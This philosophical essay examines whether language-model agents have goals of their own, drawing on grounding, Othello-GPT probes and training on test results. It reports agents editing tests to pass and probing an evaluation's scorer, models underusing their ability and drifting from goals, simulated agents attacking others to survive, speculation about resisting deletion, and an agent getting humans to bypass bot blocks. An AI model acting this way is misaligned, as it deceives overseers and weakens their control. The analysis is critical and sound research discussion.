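Barandiaran and Almendros judge language models less harshly on asymmetry. A bare model only responds to prompts, and they compare it to Leonard Shelby, the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and has to act on the notes he leaves for himself. But a model that reads its own output, keeps notes and uses tools has more influence over what happens next, so it can be less passive.

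They describe the result as a "library-that-talks". Its answers have the structure of purposeful speech because the people who wrote its training texts had purposes. The texts get their intentionality, or aboutness, from those people, and the model gets its intentionality from the texts, so the model's is derived twice.

The verdict on individuality is hard to dispute for a bare model. The verdict on normativity combines the claim that the model has no standard arising from its own organisation with the claim that it doesn't recognise failure by itself, and one can be true without the other. The second claim has become harder to defend. Barandiaran and Almendros themselves say that developers now often build self-evaluation into models that reason at length before answering. Such a model may find a mistake in its own calculation and go back without being prompted. It is then sensitive to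 error, but people still chose what counts as a mistake.

Mariel Goddu, Alva Noë and Evan Thompson argued in 2024 that language models don't know anything. They were replying to Ilker Yildirim and L. A. Paul, who had suggested that a model may pick up some of the causal structure of the world by learning to predict text. Goddu and her colleagues object that this treats the model as an agent, when it is only a model, and that the ability to predict can't produce an understanding of causes. Whether they are right about knowledge depends partly on what knowing requires, but researchers can investigate what a model has learned from prediction by looking inside it for states that track something other than the text.

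### From words to things

The linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller doubt that anything could learn what words refer to from text alone. In 2020, they imagined a very clever octopus that taps a telegraph cable between two islands and learns to imitate the islanders' small talk about trees without seeing a tree. Bender and Koller argue that when one islander describes a catapult she has just invented, the octopus won't understand what it is or how it works.

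Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that training can connect a model's inner states with the world. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) summarises their position. Mollo and Millière distinguish five kinds of *grounding*, or ways inner states can get their meaning. They consider *referential* grounding the most important, which depends on a causal history linking a state to what it is about. Training on human ratings strengthens this link, though some models can achieve referential grounding without ratings in limited domains.

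For example, suppose a model tends to answer that the capital of Australia is Sydney, because its training texts mention Sydney far more often than Canberra. Raters who check the facts mark this answer down and prefer "Canberra". Training then strengthens whatever inner state leads to "Canberra", and it does so because Canberra is the capital. On a view like Millikan's, that state has acquired a function involving the city, not just the word, so it can misrepresent the city.

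The argument depends on whether the raters check the answers. If they never do and prefer answers that sound confident, training strengthens whatever makes an answer sound that way. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* also asks what referential grounding achieves if it isn't evidence of understanding, since Mollo and Millière leave open whether language models understand anything. One answer is that grounding could give a model's states something to be right or wrong about, which a goal also needs.

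Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, make a broader case that language models represent the world. They take conditions from the main philosophical theories of representation and argue that the models meet each of them. One of their examples is Othello-GPT, which other researchers trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello without giving it the rules or a description of the board. Those researchers then used *probes*, separate programs trained to read particular facts from a model's inner activity. The probes identified each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%. The researchers had also kept a quarter of the possible games out of the model's training, and it did equally well on those.

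Goldstein and Levinstein also count training as a kind of selection, because it keeps the parameters that reduce the loss. Unlike mutations, changes to parameters aren't random, but Goldstein and Levinstein don't think this affects whether a state has a function. They also mention contrary evidence that Othello-GPT may choose its moves with thousands of separate rules of thumb instead of a few principles. They admit that a robot vacuum cleaner may meet some of their conditions to some degree, though they think language models meet them much better.

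Goldstein and Levinstein have no firm view about what the octopus could represent. They point out that scientists learn about things they can't observe by forming hypotheses about what produces the patterns they can observe, and that a capable enough octopus might do the same. They add that many current models also take in images, so an objection that applies only to text would not apply to them.

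Their evidence is a good answer to the claim that these models contain only patterns of words, but it is much less informative about goals. Othello-GPT learned to predict legal moves, so it can represent the board without trying to win. Goldstein and Levinstein accept that beliefs and desires require dispositions to act as well as representations. They find the behaviour of language models in games suggestive, but leave open whether the models' output is stable enough for goals to be the best explanation of it.

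### Grounding without a body

Even if agents need grounding, they may not need a body. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, define intelligence as a combination of motivation, prediction, causal understanding and learning from experience. They think prediction needs no grounding but the other three do, because an agent has to tell better states of its surroundings from worse ones and find out what its actions change. But a digital environment with consistent rules can provide this feedback as well as a physical one.

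In one thought experiment, a language-model agent runs on a server with internet access, and a cooperative human asks it to earn a certain amount of money by a deadline. The agent could do this without a body, by selling code fixes and small programs, comparing what each brings in, and asking the human to get it past websites that block bots.

Barandiaran and Almendros could accept most of this. The human sets the agent's goals, and Ma and Narayanan regard the ability to create new goals as a feature of human intelligence, not of intelligence in general. The two pairs disagree more deeply about survival. Ma and Narayanan think that keeping a body within its limits is just a difficult, long-lasting goal, and that a sufficiently complex digital goal could replace it. They may be right about what makes an agent intelligent. On the enactive approach, though, survival makes an animal's other successes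 and failures matter to it, and giving a machine a harder task would not make its successes and failures matter to it.

### Reproducing a norm and being bound by it

Brandom's account treats language models differently, because his test for a machine is whether it can undertake commitments and answer for them, which doesn't require a body. Language models learn from texts full of people doing this when they promise, object, withdraw claims and apologise. To predict such text well, a model has to keep track of what someone can sensibly say next, given what they have already said.

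Brandom's regress of rules is also less of a problem for language models than for older programs. In *Constitutional AI*, a method that Barandiaran and Almendros describe, a model criticises and revises its own answers against written principles, and developers then train it on the revised answers. The model has to interpret each principle, but it does so using what it has already learned, as a person does when she recognises a handle, without looking up a further rule.

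That doesn't show that the norms bind the model. Suppose Anna asks a model for a reading list, and it assures her that every book on the list exists, but one doesn't. She complains, and the model apologises. In written text, an apology often follows such a complaint, so the model might produce one even if it had no obligation to her.

What happens afterwards is better evidence. When Anna breaks her word to Ben, he remembers it, and that affects what he will accept from her tomorrow. Anna may likewise stop trusting the model, and the model may check the next title more carefully. But unless the system stores the model's record of the exchange, that record is lost when the conversation ends, and the model starts afresh with the next person.

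It is also unclear who gave Anna the assurance. The same model may be taking part in thousands of other conversations, and it could write a swindler's lines as fluently as a librarian's. Its training texts contain the norms of both. Ratings make it more likely to write like the librarian, but they change its behaviour without taking away anything it was entitled to do, much as beatings discourage people from entering Brandom's hut without a leaf.

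In practice, people hold someone other than the agent responsible for what it does. In *The Phantom Agent*, the legal scholars Gervais and Nay point out that American law already allows software to form contracts that no human reviews. The decision to use the software provides the intention that a contract requires, and the law generally binds a company to what its agents do within their authority. If a shop's language-model agent offers a customer a refund, the shop has made that commitment.

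This could change, because Brandom thinks commitments depend on how people treat one another. Adults hold children to their promises before the children fully understand what a promise is, which is partly how children learn. A child also begins by repeating what others say, but she remembers the next day what she promised, and she can lose a friend by breaking her word. A model with a lasting memory, and a reputation that affected what people let it do, would be more like her. On the social account, such a model could have commitments of its own, but on the bodily account it would still need to have something at stake.

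### Training on results

Developers can also train a model on whether it completes a task. For an agent that repairs programs, the training might work as follows.

1. The model receives a faulty program and makes several separate attempts to repair it. In each one, it can edit the code, run it and read the error messages.
2. A set of tests gives each attempt a reward of 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise.
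3. The training program compares each reward with the average for all the attempts.
4. It makes the tokens in the better attempts more likely and those in the worse attempts less likely.

Barandiaran and Almendros credit the success of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from 2025, to a method that compares the reward for each whole chain of reasoning with the average for a group of attempts. If a pass earns 1 and a failure earns 0, and two of eight attempts pass, the average reward is 0.25. Each successful attempt is 0.75 above the average, and each failed one is 0.25 below it.

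Such training rewards whole attempts, so by Butlin's standard it gives a model a goal in the minimal sense. DeepSeek's developers also used a large model to generate examples of reasoning and trained smaller models to imitate them. A smaller model that learned program repair only by imitation might make the same edits after the same error messages, yet by Butlin's standard it would have no goal, like Butlin's imagined copy of DQN. Such copies now exist and people use them for real work, which makes it even harder to believe that only the original is trying to repair anything.

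### Could software be a body?

Barandiaran and Almendros say that tools define the "bodies" of language-model agents, but they put the word in quotation marks. Some of what a body contributes to success and failure doesn't seem to require a physical body. A failed test can correct an agent regardless of what the agent expected, just as a cup's position corrects a person who reaches for it and misses.

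An agent may even make contact with code more easily than with physical objects such as cups. The word "cup" is only a name for cups, but an agent that opens a file reads the code itself and can edit it directly. This doesn't guarantee contact with what the program is for. If the program calculates wages, for example, the agent may never learn whether anyone got paid.

Barandiaran and Almendros object that a model that takes in images still lacks a sensorimotor body, because it analyses a picture without acting to see more. This objection applies less to an agent that repairs programs. If an error message is unclear, the agent can get more information by adding a line that displays an intermediate result and running the program again.

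Such corrections matter because mistakes accumulate when nobody catches them. An agent that got each step right 98% of the time and never corrected itself would complete 50 steps without a mistake only about 36% of the time.

Software is also less like a body because an engineer can connect the same model to a web browser in the morning and a payroll system in the afternoon. The model can get evidence of failure from its tools, but they don't make the failure bad for it. If the agent deletes every file it can reach, for example, the model isn't harmed.

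### The agent that repairs a program

An agent repairing a program can succeed or fail at two things, getting the tests to pass and making the program do what its user needs.

A coding agent is sensitive to error during a job, but it is unclear whether a failed test is a failure for the agent or just more text. If the agent abandons one explanation of the fault, looks for another and checks it before editing the code again, the failed test has done more than prompt another sentence. But the effect may not last, because an agent that has failed all afternoon will make the same mistakes the next day unless it has kept notes or is trained on its earlier attempts. Giving up may also affect nothing else, because the agent often has no other goals that the failure could disrupt. Barandiaran and Rama would count that against the claim that the agent has goals of its own.

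It is harder to tell what its goal is. As with the cleaning robot and its charger, we can separate outcomes that usually occur together.

| Possible goal | One of the tests requires a wrong answer | The agent is able to edit the tests |
|---|---|---|
| All the tests pass | It makes the program give the wrong answer | It may edit the tests instead of the code |
| The program works | It keeps the right answer and reports the faulty test | It leaves the sound tests alone |
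| The user is satisfied | It does what it expects the user to prefer | It edits a test if it expects the user to approve or not to notice |

Training on results favours passing the tests over quality when the two conflict, because a trick that earns a reward becomes more likely to recur. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents involved in a security incident the month before had seemed mainly to be trying to understand how their evaluation's scorer worked. But a model may edit the tests when its instructions emphasise passing and leave them alone when the instructions emphasise quality, in which case it may have no single goal across jobs.

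The agent does worst on ownership, because nothing in its own organisation makes a broken program bad for it. It has no body that the work sustains, which Jaeger and colleagues would require, and its skills don't depend on practice, because its parameters don't degrade if nobody runs it. The user chose the task and a company chose what to reward, but that isn't decisive, since evolution gave people their hunger and curiosity.

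By contrast, Haidemariam (2026) argues in *From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning* that the newest agents maintain and revise their own goals by repeatedly evaluating what they do. He calls this *synthetic teleology* and says it requires no consciousness, only a system that remains coherent as circumstances change. He even describes such agents as autopoietic, or self-producing.

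Haidemariam's argument is conceptual, and it moves too quickly from revising goals to owning them. An agent that drops one plan for repairing a program and adopts another has changed an instrumental goal, but the user's request still determines whether the change was an improvement. The loop of planning, acting and evaluating also doesn't produce the model or the computer that runs it. The argument would be stronger for an agent that also rejected the user's request, but we would then need to know what standard the agent used.

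### Sticking to a task when everything goes wrong

Gervais and Nay tested how persistently an agent pursues an assigned goal. They asked it to build a working web server that checks who is using it. The agent ran into missing software, files it had no permission to use, conflicts over network connections and corrupted settings. They randomly varied the order and severity of these failures across 50 trials.

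The agent never switched to a different objective, even when it gave up. It rarely repeated a failed command unchanged, and it often referred to earlier failures when it changed its approach. It succeeded most often when all four kinds of failure were present. Gervais and Nay think this was because small repairs had become impossible, so the agent started again in a completely different way, sometimes in another programming language. In several trials where it gave up, it had written a complete program that couldn't run in the damaged environment.

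These results fit Barandiaran and Rama's demand that an agent change its method when something blocks the way. However, Gervais and Nay give no success rates and don't name the model in their account of the experiment. They also say that Claude Code, a programming agent, built and ran the experiment and did the preliminary evaluation with little human guidance, so they relied on one AI agent to judge another. Fifty trials also can't rule out occasional lapses. An agent that changed its objective in one trial out of 20, on average, would still keep it in all 50 trials about 8% of the time.

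In a second experiment, two agents negotiated a software licence in 100 sessions. One had instructions to keep the cost down and the other to maximise revenue, and neither had a script. They opened with extreme offers and invented budget limits without being told to. Every session ended in agreement, usually in less than half the permitted number of exchanges. Gervais and Nay take this as evidence of strategic behaviour. A buyer who cared only about the terms might sometimes walk away, so the agents may have been aiming partly at agreement, which is how most written accounts of negotiations end.

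Competing goals test an agent differently from obstacles, because they give it something else to pursue. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Rauno Arike and colleagues (2025) gave agents a goal and then exposed them to competing ones. The best agent, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting, but every model drifted to some extent. As the text got longer, the models became more likely to continue patterns in it, and this tendency correlated with drift. This is a little like the infants who reach for the toy where they found it before, because in both cases past behaviour competes with the present goal.

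An agent can also keep to its goal without using its full ability. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt et al., 2025) used simpler subtasks to estimate each model's ability, then measured how much of it the model used on a larger task. Most of the models did worse than their abilities allowed. Both studies used models that are now old, but they show that doing a task well, staying on it and using one's full ability are different things.

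None of these experiments can show that a goal is the agent's own. The agents usually reread their instructions at every step. Similarly, Leonard Shelby in *Memento* keeps pursuing the same man because he has tattooed the details on his body, and he would pursue someone else if the tattoos were different.

### Survival without instructions

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, looked for goals that nobody had assigned. They put language-model agents in a simulated 30-by-30 grid. An agent uses 2 units of energy when it moves and 1 when it stays still, gains 50 when it finds food, and dies when it runs out. Agents can share energy, reproduce, or kill others and take their energy. The researchers explained these rules to the agents but didn't tell them to survive.

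In one experiment, two agents started next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. In another, the agents did have a task, to collect treasure to the north, but a zone of deadly poison lay in the way. The table gives the results for five of the eight models. Masumori and Ikegami also repeated the first experiment with one added sentence, in which they told the agents that they were players in a simulation game.

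| Model | Attacked the other agent | Attacked when told it was a game | Went for the treasure despite the poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 16.7% | 33.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude-3.5-Haiku | 0% | 0% | 33.3% |
| Claude-Sonnet-4 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Claude-3.5-Haiku shared its energy in 83.3% of the trials without food. All five models went for the treasure every time when the path to it was safe. In a separate experiment with plenty of food, agents running on GPT-4o-mini reproduced without being told to.

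Masumori and Ikegami conclude that some models have genuine survival instincts, but say researchers still need to find out whether the behaviour reflects real goals or sophisticated pattern matching. The evidence for instincts is weak. The percentages are all multiples of one sixth, which suggests about six trials of each kind, so GPT-4o may have gone from five attacks to one. Five of the eight models never attacked in the trials without food. The behaviour also mostly disappeared when a game was mentioned, which would be strange for an instinct.

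The instructions also hint at survival without making it an explicit goal. They mention dying and killing, and each agent is told how many steps it has survived and who its descendants are. Masumori and Ikegami found similar behaviour when they left out the word "kill", but much of this language remained. It is also unclear why agents turned back from the poison. They may have been protecting themselves, or they may have judged the task impossible because a dead agent can't collect treasure.

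Masumori and Ikegami trace the behaviour to training on human text, in which people constantly reason about how to stay alive, and this seems the most likely explanation. A model that has learned how people behave in desperate situations will often continue a story about one in the same way, and calling the situation a game changes what kind of story it is. An agent that imitates self-preservation may still harm someone just as much as one that fears death.

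But it isn't evidence that dying would be bad for the model. When an agent's energy runs out, the program removes it from the grid, but the model that chose its moves keeps working and can choose moves for the surviving agents. A real threat to the model, such as a plan to delete it, would make a better test. Even then, the model might resist because it is imitating stories about machines that refuse to be switched off, or because it can't finish its task if it is deleted.

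### An agent that has to pay its way

Masumori and Ikegami suggest that autonomous agents might one day have to be useful to society to get the resources they need. Ma and Narayanan's imagined agent could already earn money, and Gervais and Nay say that the laws of several American states allow an AI system to run a company without continuous human oversight. Suppose such an agent had to pay for the computer it ran on, and stopped running when it couldn't pay.

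Losing a customer would then have consequences for the agent without a training program having to calculate them. If only the agents that earned enough to cover their costs kept running and copied themselves, selection would also shape their interest in money, which would no longer come only from imitating what people write.

The agent's existence would still be less precarious than a frog's. The computer's owner would switch it off under a contract, much as the reaper in Ray's Tierra deleted programs because Ray had written it to. The agent's files would remain intact, and anyone who paid the bill could restart it. A tenant who can't pay her rent may also lose her home because of a contract, but the cold will then harm her regardless of the contract's terms.
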